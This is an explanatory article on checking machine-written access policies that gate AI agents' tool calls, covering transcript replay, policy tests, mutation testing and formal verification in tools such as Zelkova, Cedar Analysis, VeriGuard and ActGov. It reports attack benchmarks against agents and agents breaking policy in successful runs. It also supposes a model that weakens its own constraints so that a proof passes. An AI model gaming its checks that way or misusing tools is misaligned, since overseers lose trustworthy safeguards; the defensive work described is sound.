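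To repair the rule, the order's age needs to come from the shop's order records. Adding `order_age` to the refund tool's inputs would let the rule pass every static check, but the agent fills in those inputs. If it misread the date or accepted a false one from a persuasive customer, the refund would go through. NOMOS follows a similar principle, since its gate accepts facts from tool results and the user's messages but never from the agent's claims.

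The shop also has to decide what happens when the date is missing. The current rule doesn't forbid the refund in that case. It would be safer to permit refunds only when the order is at most 90 days old, so that a refund with no date isn't permitted. That condition has to go into the permit rules for both support staff and managers, because a request needs to satisfy only one of them.

Generated policies don't handle missing fields consistently. In the medical policy from *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, two rules read the same field, which records whether the user has confirmed a change to a patient's record. If the field is missing, one rule blocks every change and the other blocks none. Each rule tests whether the field exists before reading it, so neither causes an error.

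A one-letter mismatch in an argument's name can disable a rule. When the NOMOS developers adapted their system to another benchmark, the compiler produced a rule against unknown recipients that read the argument `recipient`. The email tool called it `recipients`, so the rule never blocked an email. More simulated attacks on the agent succeeded with such silent rules in place than after the developers added a check for them.

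Rejecting a broken rule leaves its requirement unenforced, just as deleting it would. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant that turns written policies into automatic actions, such as closing the windows when the air conditioning comes on. If an action's arguments don't match a real tool, the system drops the action and treats the rule as advice. Treating a rule as advice may be acceptable for car windows, but not for refunds. NOMOS records each rejection in its report, but somebody has to read the report for this to help.

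### Replaying past activity

A rule can pass all these checks and still refuse the wrong requests. NOMOS looks for such rules in transcripts of an agent that worked without a gate. Using only the runs in which the agent completed its task, it flags a rule-tool pair for repair if the rule would have refused at least 90% of the tool's calls.

Replaying past activity caught a mistake in a telecom policy. The policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler reversed the meaning and forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule had a known condition and suitable tools, so it passed every static check. In the replay, it refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. About half of the successful runs included such a request, so the rule would have disrupted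 much of the agent's work.

The compiler had attached the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of the 44 calls in the replay. A ban on restoring a line while a bill is overdue makes sense, so the developers recommend repairing one pairing of condition and tool at a time and keeping the rest of the rule. But the replay is weak evidence that this second pairing is useful. The pairing blocked no calls in any of the 456 telecom runs, successful or not, and a rule that did nothing would have produced the same result.

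The telecom rule is also the only fault that this method has caught in the published tests. The developers explain that they set the threshold at 90% because the bad rule refused almost all of the calls, but not every one, so they chose the threshold knowing which rule it had to catch. Replay flagged nothing in the airline and retail domains, where the highest refusal rate was 5 out of 6 bookings, even though one airline rule applies more broadly than its clause. Most of the high rates arose because the original agent often made several changes after one confirmation, while the gate requires a new confirmation for each change.

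Replay is also common in ordinary access control. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that replays the last 90 days of access attempts under both the current and proposed policies. It reports only the attempts whose outcome differs between the two, so earlier policy changes don't distort the result. The simulation fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries, and the tool can't evaluate grants that depend on conditions. It also misses access that nobody used during the period, so an accountant who opens a ledger once a year could lose access without appearing in the results.

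### Are successful runs a good guide?

Benchmarks usually count a run as successful if it ends in the right state, for example with the right flight booked, even if the agent broke rules along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that NOMOS used. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of successful runs involved at least one violation. A few runs succeeded by accident, for example when the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out.

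Those figures overstate the problem for replay, because many of the violations were in what the agent said, such as misquoting the policy or inventing a price, and a replay of tool calls ignores these. Cao and colleagues reviewed the 131 tainted airline successes by hand and found that policy-breaking actions made up only 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model. In NOMOS's own retail data, 52 of the 239 successful runs broke one of the hand-written rules, mostly because the agent made a second change without getting a new confirmation.

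A correct rule will therefore refuse some calls in successful runs, and it may refuse nearly all of them if the agent habitually broke that rule. In the evaluation in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the recorded runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record. The rule requiring confirmation before a change fired 416 times. The paper presents the high block rate as evidence that its rules cover more of the written policy, which may be right. But a rule that wrongly refused every change would also produce a high block rate, so someone has to read the blocked calls to determine whether the refusals were correct.

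Replay, like a log-only trial, is better at finding rules that are too restrictive than rules that are too permissive, because ordinary work includes few requests that a policy should deny. Replay also can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal, because the recorded agent continues as if the refused call had gone through.

### Do these checks make a prover unnecessary?

The NOMOS paper argues that other systems use provers, solvers or generated test suites without having measured which faults those tools prevent. In its two compilations, simple comparisons of names were enough to detect every kind of structural fault observed. Detecting the telecom mistake required transcripts, but not a prover.

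The argument is convincing for those faults. But the checks are simple partly because people had already done the difficult work of writing the vocabulary and filling in the tables. Comparing names won't reveal that the code behind a condition doesn't match its name, or that the model picked a condition with a different meaning from the clause. The developers also counted the kinds of fault they knew about, and a solver might have found others in the same rules.

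One known gap is that two rules can each pass every check and still deadlock together. Suppose one rule blocks order lookups until the customer has logged in, and another blocks the login tool until the agent has looked up an order. Neither rule blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition, but together they prevent the agent from using either tool. The developers built such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

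Even this doesn't need a prover in simple cases. A program could list the tools that no rule blocks, work out which conditions they can clear, add the tools that this unblocks, and repeat until nothing changes. The agent can never use a tool that isn't on the final list.

A solver becomes useful when the answer depends on values. In an AWS example, one rule forbids every refund amount that another permits, so all refunds to gold customers are blocked. Comparing names can show only that both rules read the refund amount. Cedar Analysis can detect the conflict because it reasons about all possible amounts at once.

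Heavier methods also help with rules about a whole sequence of actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. No single tool call violates this rule, because the agent breaks it by stopping too early. *CaMeLoT* checks the agent's plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers rules that depend on earlier calls, such as allowing a change only once even if the agent retries after an unclear response. It checks its proofs when the policy is built, so it doesn't need to construct a proof for each call.

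However, none of these methods replaces validation. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) make this point about Cedar Analysis in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, and they leave it to whoever is responsible for the data to set the upper limit on what an agent may do.

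## What do tests catch, and who decides the right answers?

A policy test pairs a request with the decision the policy should give. Replay covers only requests that somebody has already made, but a tester can invent any request, including the forbidden ones that rarely come up in ordinary work.

For both positive and negative tests, testers choose values on and next to every limit, because a rule that confuses "at most" with "less than" goes wrong at only one value. The online shop's first requirement lets support staff refund up to $200, but the generated rule permits refunds only when the amount is under 200:

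| Refund by support staff | Expected decision | Policy's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | Allow | Allow |
| $199.99 | Allow | Allow |
| $200 | Allow | Deny |
| $200.01 | Deny | Deny |
| $500 | Deny | Deny |

Only the test at exactly $200 reveals the error. The error makes the policy too strict, so a customer with a $200 claim has to wait for a manager. In a forbid rule, the same error could allow a request that should be denied.

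A test can also pass because its data is unrealistic. To test the shop's 90-day rule, someone might send a request with `order_age` set to 120. The policy would deny it, as expected, but the real refund tool never sends that field. Testers can avoid this by building requests only from fields that the engine will receive in production.

### What 500 random tests can show

Limits are easy to test because they are written in the rules. Some faults depend on combinations that nobody thinks of, and looking for those with random requests takes little effort. But a few hundred random tests are weaker evidence than they seem.

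Suppose a fault affects 0.1% of requests. One random test misses it with probability 0.999, so 500 independent tests all miss it with probability

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The faulty policy would therefore pass the whole suite about 61% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting the fault.

If a policy passes all 500 tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.6%, by the 3/n rule used for log-only trials. A shop with 10,000 refund requests a month could still be getting up to 60 wrong.

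That bound holds only for requests drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a program picks refund amounts uniformly at random between one cent and $500. It picks exactly $200 once in 50,000 tries on average, so 500 tests have about a 1% chance of finding the fault in the shop's policy. Real employees probably refund exactly $200 quite often, because it is a round number and the most they are supposed to give. If 2% of live refunds are for $200, the live failure rate is more than three times the bound the tests seemed to establish. The bound doesn't apply to tests that a person or a language model made up, because those aren't random samples.

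### Coverage and planted faults

About twenty years ago, researchers began measuring how thorough policy tests are. In *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, Martin, Xie and Yu (2006) measured which parts of a policy a test suite exercises. In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, Martin and Xie (2007) then planted faults in policies to see whether the tests would detect them. Both papers dealt with XACML, an older policy language based on XML.

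Rule coverage is the share of rules that at least one test brings into play. Condition coverage is stricter, because each condition has to come out true in one test and false in another:

condition coverage = (conditions seen true + conditions seen false) / (2 × number of conditions)

Five tests are enough to bring the shop's policy to 100% on both measures: a $50 refund by support staff on a recent order, a $500 refund by support staff, a refund by a manager, a refund by an employee on their own order, and a refund on an order 120 days old. Every rule applies at least once, and every condition is true in at least one test and false in another, but no test uses a refund of exactly $200. Coverage also can't reveal a missing rule, because it is measured only on the rules that exist.

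Mutation testing examines the test suite more directly. A program makes many copies of the policy, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a deleted rule or a permit turned into a forbid. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant and the original policy give different decisions on that test. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it kills, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original.

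*Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) summarises the scores from earlier experiments. Suites built for rule coverage killed only 50% to 64% of the mutants. Suites built for a much stricter standard, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, killed 98% to 100%. But later work found policies on which the two kinds of suite scored as low as 26% and 50% respectively, so a method that does well on sample policies may do badly on others.

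Xu and colleagues also worked out that a request reveals a fault only if it reaches the faulty part of the policy, that part gives a different result from the correct version, and the difference changes the final decision. To reveal the shop's fault, a request must therefore come from support staff, be for exactly $200, and break no other rule. A request for a $200 refund on the employee's own order would not reveal the fault, because the policy denies that request anyway.

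A mutation score depends on which faults the program introduces. Xu and colleagues list 14 ways to alter a policy, and none of them changes "less than" to "at most". A suite could kill every mutant on that list and still have no test at $200. If the shop added this alteration to the list, its five tests would not kill the resulting mutant. Here the mutant is the correct policy and the original is faulty. Mutation testing can show that the suite doesn't distinguish the two, but somebody still has to decide which one the shop wants.

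### When the policy and its tests share a mistake

Software engineers call the source of a test's expected answers the test oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. Early tools for testing policies could generate requests from the policy's own text, but as *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) points out, administrators still had to check the answers by hand. A change to the policy could also make the old answers wrong.

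Language models can write both test requests and their expected answers, but these tests can miss errors when the policy is based on the same reading of the requirement. If a model misreads "up to $200" as "under $200", the policy will deny a $200 request and the test will expect that denial. The test will then pass, making the misreading appear verified. More tests based on the same misreading will also pass. Prose2Policy has this weakness because it derives both policies and tests from the same extracted components.

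### Repairing tests to fit the policy

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who developed Prose2Policy, have since published a revised pipeline in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026). It uses a program to repair tests that a model has written badly. A model often leaves a necessary field out of a positive test, which makes a correct policy fail.

For a positive test, the program reads the conditions in the generated rule and adds any missing values to the request so that it satisfies every condition. For a negative test, the program checks whether the request satisfies all the conditions for access. If so, it changes one value so that the request no longer satisfies them all.

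Both repairs use information from the policy under test, which can hide the policy's faults. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list a common error in which the requirement mentions "the assigned nurse" but the rule permits any nurse. A good negative test would send a request from a nurse who is not assigned to the patient, and the faulty policy would allow it. The repair, as described, would treat the test as badly built because the request satisfies every condition in the rule. The program might then change the role from nurse to clerk. The policy would deny the new request, and the test would pass.

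Positive tests miss the opposite error. If the model includes a condition that isn't in the requirement, the repair adds a matching value to the request, so the test can't show that the rule is too narrow.

The pipeline also has two checks that start from the original sentence, so they don't depend on the policy. One looks for phrases such as "their own records" and makes sure that the rule has an ownership condition. The other looks for words such as "pending" and makes sure that the rule has a condition on the record's status. Policies generated by a single direct prompt lacked the ownership condition in three of five cases and the status condition in four of nine, while the pipeline's policies always had them. These samples are small, and the checks cover only two kinds of qualifier, so they wouldn't help with the assigned nurse.

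The pipeline produced a correct policy for 50.3% of 372 access-control statements, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Both used Claude. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, satisfied a style checker and passed its positive and negative tests.

Most of the difference comes from statements for which the single prompt produced no code. It returned a policy for only 77 of the 372 statements, while the pipeline accepted 206. On the 77 statements that both handled, the pipeline succeeded 90.9% of the time and the prompt 74.0%. The pipeline produced 130 more correct policies, 117 of them for statements where the prompt had produced no code. A user could have asked again, so the comparison probably overstates the pipeline's advantage.

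Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't establish that a policy means the same as its requirement. They list separating the tests from the policy as future work, perhaps using a different model or people.

### Generated tests and hand-written tests

An experiment from IBM gives some idea of how much generated tests miss. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, built ToolGuard, which writes a guard for each of an agent's tools. A guard is a piece of code that runs just before the tool and blocks calls that break the policy. ToolGuard builds it in three steps:

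1. A model links passages of the policy document to the tools they govern, and writes examples of requests that comply with each passage and requests that violate it. An expert can review these.
2. A model turns each example into a test. If the guard needs facts from another tool, such as the number of free seats on a flight, the model makes up that tool's reply.
3. A model writes the guard and revises it until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.

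For the evaluation, one team member wrote 61 separate tests by hand, and another reviewed them. The tests covered the six tools that change data in an airline benchmark. The best guards, which GPT-4.1 wrote, passed an average of 82% of these tests when people had linked the passages to the tools, and 75% when a model had linked them.

Guards that a model had revised to pass one suite still failed about a fifth of another suite for the same policy. The generated tests don't explain all of that gap. Some guards may have run out of attempts before passing those tests, and Zwerdling and colleagues don't report how many. They also found that many wrong refusals happened because the guard's code crashed.

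The drop from 82% to 75% is smaller, but it shows more clearly what generated tests can't catch. When the linking model overlooks a passage, ToolGuard writes neither a guard nor a test for it, so its own suite can't detect the omission, but a person who writes tests from the document can. The linking model found only 77% of the relevant passages. However, there were only 61 tests, so the seven-point drop amounts to just a few failures.

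Each generated test also covers only one requirement. This makes the tests simpler to write, but they can't show what happens when two requirements apply to the same request. *NOMOS* makes a similar criticism, that ToolGuard's assurance extends only as far as its generated tests. The hand-written suite is better evidence because its expected answers don't come from the same model, though they still reflect one team's reading of the policy.

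The guards raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Because all 22 tasks involve a forbidden request, the result is weak evidence about how the guards handle legitimate ones. The models also date from 2025, and current ones would probably write better guards. But any policy passage that a better model misses will still be absent from both the guard and the test suite, so the tests won't catch the omission.

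### Answers from documentation and from running the tool

Sometimes the right answers already exist. *From Plain English to XACML Policies* (Paratore, Marchetti and Calabrò, 2025) used six sample policies from the manual of an access-management product, each with four requests and the correct decisions. Claude needed 9 to 11 rounds of correction before its versions of five of the policies gave the right answers. One error along the way was reading "any user" as a user named "any".

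The researchers kept the sixth policy for a final trial, and Claude's version gave the right answer to all four requests. An expert then compared it with the manual's policy and found that the two checked a user's groups differently. One tested whether a set of groups was contained in another, while the other required only one group in common. The two policies would give some users different decisions, but none of the four requests involved such a user. Paratore and colleagues accepted the policies as equivalent because the English description didn't specify which check to use. They call agreement on the sample requests "necessary but not sufficient".

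Another approach is to run the tool call and check the result. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) records the outcome of each call to help determine whether it complied with the policy, and has people review the final test sets. This is useful when a call's effects are hard to predict from its text. But the outcome shows only what happened, so someone still has to know whether the policy should have allowed it.

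### Tests from a different model

Most organisations have neither a manual with worked answers nor the time to write hundreds of tests. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one model to write the policy and a model from another company to write the tests. The system works on existing applications and uses their code, programmers' comments and documentation to infer who should have access. It took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57 per application.

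The evaluation covered 228 public software projects. The developers' own policies couldn't be used to decide the right answers, because 41% to 56% of them, depending on the language, failed their language's validator. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote new policies, while GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 wrote tests from the same material. The test-writing models had to cite the lines that supported each expected decision. Where the material allowed, they wrote pairs of tests whose requests differed in one detail, so that a correct policy would allow one and deny the other.

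Two people then reviewed a random sample of 390 tests, 130 for each language:

| Policy language | Policy and test agree | Sampled tests judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

OpenFGA policies grant access through relationships, such as owning a document, and 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition. More than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more, which probably explains the lower agreement.

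When a policy and a test disagree, either could be wrong. Reparo checks the test first by having the test-writing model work out the answer again from the source material. If the material supports the original answer, the policy is wrong. In a bookshop application, for example, a test required the policy to stop a user from viewing a certain book. A comment in the code made an exception for that user, so the policy was right and the model corrected the test.

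Mostofa and colleagues don't report how many disagreements were due to faulty tests and how many to faulty policies, but their review of the sample allows a rough estimate. About 7% of the Cedar tests were faulty, while 13.5% to 18% disagreed with the policy. Even if every faulty test had caused a disagreement, the policies would have been wrong on about 7% to 11% of the tests. The same calculation for Rego gives 11% to 15%. So a substantial share of the disagreements in both languages were probably due to faults in the policies.

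The OpenFGA figures suggest that tests and the policy may share a misreading, which is a different problem. About 3% of the sampled tests were faulty, but fewer than 2% of all tests disagreed with the policy. If the sample is representative, some faulty tests must have agreed with the policy, as a shared misreading would cause them to. This evidence is weak because it comes from only four faulty tests, and "faulty" could mean ambiguous or badly formed as well as wrong.

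Reparo's procedure can't find such cases, because it rechecks an answer only when the answer disagrees with the policy. This probably raises the agreement figures too, since the recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement but rarely does the reverse. The tests also left much of each policy untested. For Cedar, the combined tests from the two test-writing models exercised only 71% to 75% of the rules.

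Using a different model helps more when the two models' mistakes are independent. Suppose each model misreads 10% of requirements. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same requirement only 1% of the time. If the mistakes come from ambiguous sentences, both models may misread the same ones, and the rate of shared mistakes could approach 10%. Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated because the policy and the tests are based on the same material.

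Giving the two models different information may matter more than using different models. In a trial on 12 Cedar projects, policies agreed with 91.9% of the tests when the model that wrote them was given the code, comments and documentation. Without the documentation, agreement fell to 47.7%, mainly because the policies lacked rules that the tests checked for. The tests were good at exposing requirements that the policy-writing model hadn't been given, but they can't expose a requirement that is missing from the source material altogether.

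A policy can pass every test without anyone knowing whether it matches what the developers intended. In one project, a photo-sharing application, the developers' policy let a single named user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The generated policy let any logged-in user view it. Mostofa and colleagues regard this as a sensible generalisation, and judging by the album's name they may well be right. But if the developers meant to share the album with one person, the new policy exposes it to every logged-in user. The generated policies agreed with all 16 tests for that project, so nothing in the results would have prompted anyone to ask the developers what they had meant.

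## What does formal verification prove about a policy?

Formal verification covers every possible request, including those that no tester would think of. A program translates the policy into a logical formula, adds a description of the mistake to look for, and searches for a request that fits both. Any request it finds is a counterexample, which people can confirm by sending it to the policy engine. If the program establishes that no such request exists, it has proved that the policy never makes that mistake.

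### How a policy becomes a formula

Each rule becomes the conditions under which it applies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, present Zelkova, a tool that Amazon built to analyse AWS's access policies. Zelkova joins the permit rules with "or" and then excludes whatever a forbid rule covers:

allowed = (permit₁ or permit₂ or …) and not (forbid₁ or forbid₂ or …)

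Suppose the online shop has repaired the two faults that earlier checks exposed. Support staff can now refund exactly $200, and both permit rules require an order at most 90 days old. The engine gets each order's date and owner from the shop's order records. The policy's three rules then have these conditions:

- S: the requester is support staff, the amount is at most $200, and the order is at most 90 days old.
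- M: the requester is a manager, and the order is at most 90 days old.
- F: the requester is support staff and owns the order.

The policy allows a request when

(S or M) and not F

This short formula describes the whole permit set, however many requests it contains. A program called an SMT solver can then search for values that make the formula true. It picks a combination of conditions to treat as true and checks whether they can hold together. For example, no amount is both at most $200 and over $500, so the solver can discard every combination that includes both conditions without trying each amount.

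### The manager who refunds their own order

The requirement "nobody may refund their own order" becomes a question for the solver: is there an allowed request in which the requester owns the order? As a formula, this is

(S or M) and not F and (the requester owns the order)

If the requester is support staff, F applies and there is no solution. If the requester is a manager, F doesn't apply and M can be true. The solver would return a request such as this:

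| Requester | Order's owner | Amount | Order's age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A manager | The same manager | $40 | 10 days |

The model had written "support staff" in a rule that should cover everyone. The shop's tests missed the error because the only one that tried a refund on an employee's own order used a member of support staff, and the policy correctly denied it. A test with a manager would also have found the error, but somebody would have had to think of it. The query leaves the role open, so the solver covers every role, including managers.

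Once the shop changes the rule so that no one can refund their own order, a solution to the query would need a requester who both owns and doesn't own the order. The query therefore has no solution for any role, amount or date.

### Emptiness, containment and equivalence

A few kinds of query cover most questions about policies. The simplest is emptiness, which checks whether a policy P can ever allow a request. If the formula for P has no solution, P denies every request.

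Containment compares two policies. P is contained in Q if Q allows every request that P allows. A single request that P allows and Q denies is enough to break containment, and any solution of "P and not Q" is such a request. Therefore

P ⊆ Q exactly when "P and not Q" has no solution

Two policies are equivalent if each is contained in the other. Running the query in both directions gives four possible results:

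| Solution to "P and not Q"? | Solution to "Q and not P"? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | P and Q are equivalent |
| No | Yes | P is less permissive |
| Yes | No | P is more permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Each allows something that the other denies |

Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a folder of course files. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. "X and not Y" has no solution, so X is contained in Y, but "Y and not X" has many. For example, Y lets a student read the class roster. It also lets a stranger read the answers, presumably because its author had only students in mind.

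Zelkova's users write the property they want to check as another policy, so they don't have to learn a separate logical language. Suppose a university wants to allow downloads only from its own network. It writes a ceiling policy with two permit rules, one for downloads from that network and one for every action other than a download. Without the second rule, the ceiling would also exclude uploads, which are irrelevant to the property. The university's real policy has the property if the ceiling allows every request that the real policy allows.

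A floor, by contrast, is a set of requests that the policy must allow. One floor for the shop is refunds of up to $200 by support staff, on other people's orders, within 90 days. The query "floor and not allowed" searches for a refund in this set that the policy denies. With the original limit of "under 200", the only solutions are refunds of exactly $200. The solver finds that amount from the two formulas, while a tester would have to choose it deliberately. The floor must still state the limit correctly, which raises the separate question of where targets come from.

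### Faults that make sense for any policy

Some properties don't depend on the organisation. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source toolkit that looks for several faults of this kind. Each is a query that ought to have a solution but doesn't:

| Fault | Query with no solution |
| --- | --- |
| A permit rule can never apply | permit₁ |
| Another permit rule makes it redundant | permit₁ and not permit₂ |
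| A forbid rule cancels it completely | permit₁ and not forbid₁ |
| The policy denies every request for some action | allowed and (the action is A) |

A check for a policy that allows everything is similar, since such a policy leaves "not allowed" without a solution.

The shop's policy passes all these checks with the manager fault still in it. Support staff and managers can both make some refunds, neither permit rule covers the other, and the forbid rule cancels neither. The generic checks look for rules that almost no author would want. Another shop might allow managers to refund their own orders, so the solver can find the fault only by comparing the policy with this shop's own requirement.

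Passing generic checks is therefore weak evidence that a generated policy is right. The checks still catch real errors, and they take little effort because nobody has to write a property first.

Built-in checks can also look for a danger that most organisations share. In one of Zelkova's examples, a message queue is supposed to accept messages from only one source, but its policy uses an operator that tests the source only if the request includes one. A request with no source therefore satisfies the condition, and anyone can send messages to the queue. Zelkova's check for public access detects this. AWS can offer the same check to every customer because few of them want a queue that anyone can write to.

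Properties specific to one organisation are harder to obtain. According to SoS-VO's *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, few AWS customers have the skills to write them formally. AWS's Access Analyzer therefore finds properties that a policy already has, and the customer indicates which ones they intended.

### From Margrave to Zelkova

Researchers were verifying access policies long before language models wrote them. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) introduced Margrave, a tool for policies in the XACML language. They tested it on a university's grading rules, under which faculty members assign final grades and students receive them. One property they checked was that nobody could both assign and receive final grades.

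Margrave's counterexamples included a faculty member who was also a student, so the researchers added a constraint that no one holds both roles. When they then gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty, Margrave found that an assistant who was also a student could assign final grades. They next let relatives of faculty take courses, and Margrave found a person who was both a relative and a faculty member, such as a professor married to another professor.

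The proof depends on the constraint on roles, which is an assumption about the university rather than a rule the policy enforces. If an administrator later gives someone both roles, the proof no longer covers that person.

Margrave could also compare two versions of a policy without any written properties. After the mistaken change for teaching assistants, it listed eight newly allowed combinations of roles, actions and grades. Four involved final grades, which the change should not have affected. Fisler and colleagues point out that people rarely manage to write down every property they care about, so a list of differences can expose mistakes that property checks miss. Somebody still has to read the list and recognise the mistake. A later presentation of the tool, SoS-VO's *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, includes the principle "prefer examples to proofs".

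Speed was not a serious obstacle even in 2005, when Margrave checked twelve properties of a policy for conference-management software, each too quickly for a millisecond clock to measure. Some of the violations it reported came from the researchers' model of the policy, while others appeared to be real bugs.

Margrave represented a policy as a decision diagram, a branching structure of yes-or-no questions such as "is the requester a student?". It didn't handle complex conditions or different types of data, so a limit such as $200 would have been hard to express. Amazon's Zelkova, described in 2018, uses SMT solvers, which can reason about numbers and text directly. It answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS services were using it millions of times a day. As published, it reported which of two policies was more permissive, or that they were equivalent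 or incomparable. Backes and colleagues left it to future work to show the user a concrete request.

AWS still uses automated reasoning for this purpose. Pogorelec mentions Access Analyzer and a check for whether a storage bucket is open to the internet.

### Cedar Analysis and a refactoring mistake

Zelkova had to work with an existing language, whereas AWS could design Cedar with analysis in mind. AWS released Cedar as open source in May 2023, according to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023). Cedar Analysis followed, and like Zelkova it relies on an SMT solver.

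AWS's main example is a photo-sharing app whose policy has a single rule. Users may view a photo if they own it, or if it is an image file that isn't private:

owner or (image and not private)

A developer splits this into three rules to make it easier to read. One permits owners, one permits everyone to view image files, and a third forbids viewing private files:

(owner or image) and not private

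Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is less permissive than the old one, although the two look alike. The query "old and not new" has a solution, which is a request by an owner to view their own private photo. The new version's forbid rule blocks this request because no permit rule can override it. AWS repairs the policy by putting the exception for private files inside the rule about image files, and the tool then proves that the repaired policy is equivalent to the old one.

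Equivalence checking is a good use of formal verification when a developer means to change only a policy's wording. The new policy is compared with the old one, so nobody has to write a property, and any difference in behavior is a mistake. A newly generated policy usually has no trusted predecessor, so equivalence checking is less useful until someone has approved a version.

### Comparing an agent's permissions before and after a change

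NVIDIA's OpenShell is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which an agent works. Its supervisor program checks the agent's outgoing requests and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it.

Watson applies containment queries to changes in these permissions. To see what a proposed change would add, the solver looks for a solution to

new and not old

A solution is a request that the agent could make only after the change.

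Since harmless-looking additions can combine into a dangerous one, it also helps to compare every version with a fixed limit:

new and not boundary

NVIDIA says that OpenShell's prover checks whether an agent's modelled permissions stay within boundaries that the operator has set. The check includes access that service providers add when the agent connects to them, even if the agent's own policy doesn't list all of it. The proof can't cover a route to data that the model of those permissions leaves out.

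OpenShell's prover also has generic checks. The notes on an early version of its code list dangers that include routes for leaking data and ways around a ban on writing. OpenShell is now adopting Cedar for its sandbox policies. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives as one reason that a program can always decide how two Cedar policies compare.

These comparisons treat each request separately. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that when a call can use up a permission, even widening a permission can block a legitimate task.

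### VeriGuard's proofs about Python code

A policy can also be an ordinary program. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write a Python function that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. A model also writes the constraints that the function must satisfy. A precondition is a fact that must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition is one that must hold when it finishes. In the standard notation, the verifier has to prove

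{precondition} function {postcondition}

For the shop, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the order exists. The postcondition could be that the function returns "deny" whenever the requester owns the order.

Before the proof, VeriGuard looks for ambiguities in the user's instructions and either asks the user to resolve them or chooses plausible readings itself. It generates tests and revises the function until the function passes them. A program called Nagini then tries to prove that the function satisfies its constraints. If Nagini finds a violation, the model uses the error to revise the function or the constraints.

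Letting the model revise the constraints is risky. If the shop's function wrongly allowed managers to refund their own orders, the model could make the proof succeed by limiting the postcondition to support staff. The proof would be valid, but managers could still refund their own orders. The loop also stops after a fixed number of attempts, so whoever deploys the function has to check that the loop ended with a proof.

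Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks designed to make agents misuse their tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the average attack success rate fell from 51.9% to zero, while task completion rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. A simpler defence, which used a language model to judge directly whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. VeriGuard had higher average task completion than this defence with all four models tested.

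It's unclear how much of this came from formal verification. VeriGuard's generated policy alone reduced attack success from 53.5% to about 10%. Adding the checks that come before the proof reduced it to zero, so there were no successful attacks left for formal verification to prevent. The proof may still exclude failures that none of the benchmark's attacks caused, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

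The results also depended on what happened after the policy detected a violation, which a proof about the function's decision doesn't cover. Ending the whole task stopped every attack but left no tasks completed. Telling the agent about the violation and letting it make a new plan raised completion to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Warning the agent and also blocking the offending tool call stopped the attacks and gave the 63.3% completion rate.

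On another benchmark, which restricts what particular users may do on websites, VeriGuard made the right decision 95% to 97% of the time. Most of its errors were refusals of actions it should have allowed. Errors can survive verification because a model writes the constraints and, at run time, a model fills in the function's inputs from the agent's text. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users have to check whether the constraints express what they meant.

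### ActGov's condition for deployment

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes rules from tool descriptions, examples of legitimate tasks and records of successful attacks. An update takes effect only if it passes the solver's check against a set of safety assertions, such as one that forbids sending data outside on the instructions of an untrusted email.

ActGov describes each proposed tool call with a record, a fixed list of facts that each have a limited number of possible values. One fact is whether the task permits the tool, and another is where an argument came from. For each safety assertion, the solver searches for a record r and a decision v that satisfy

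(r is a possible record) and (the policy gives decision v for r) and not (the assertion holds for r and v)

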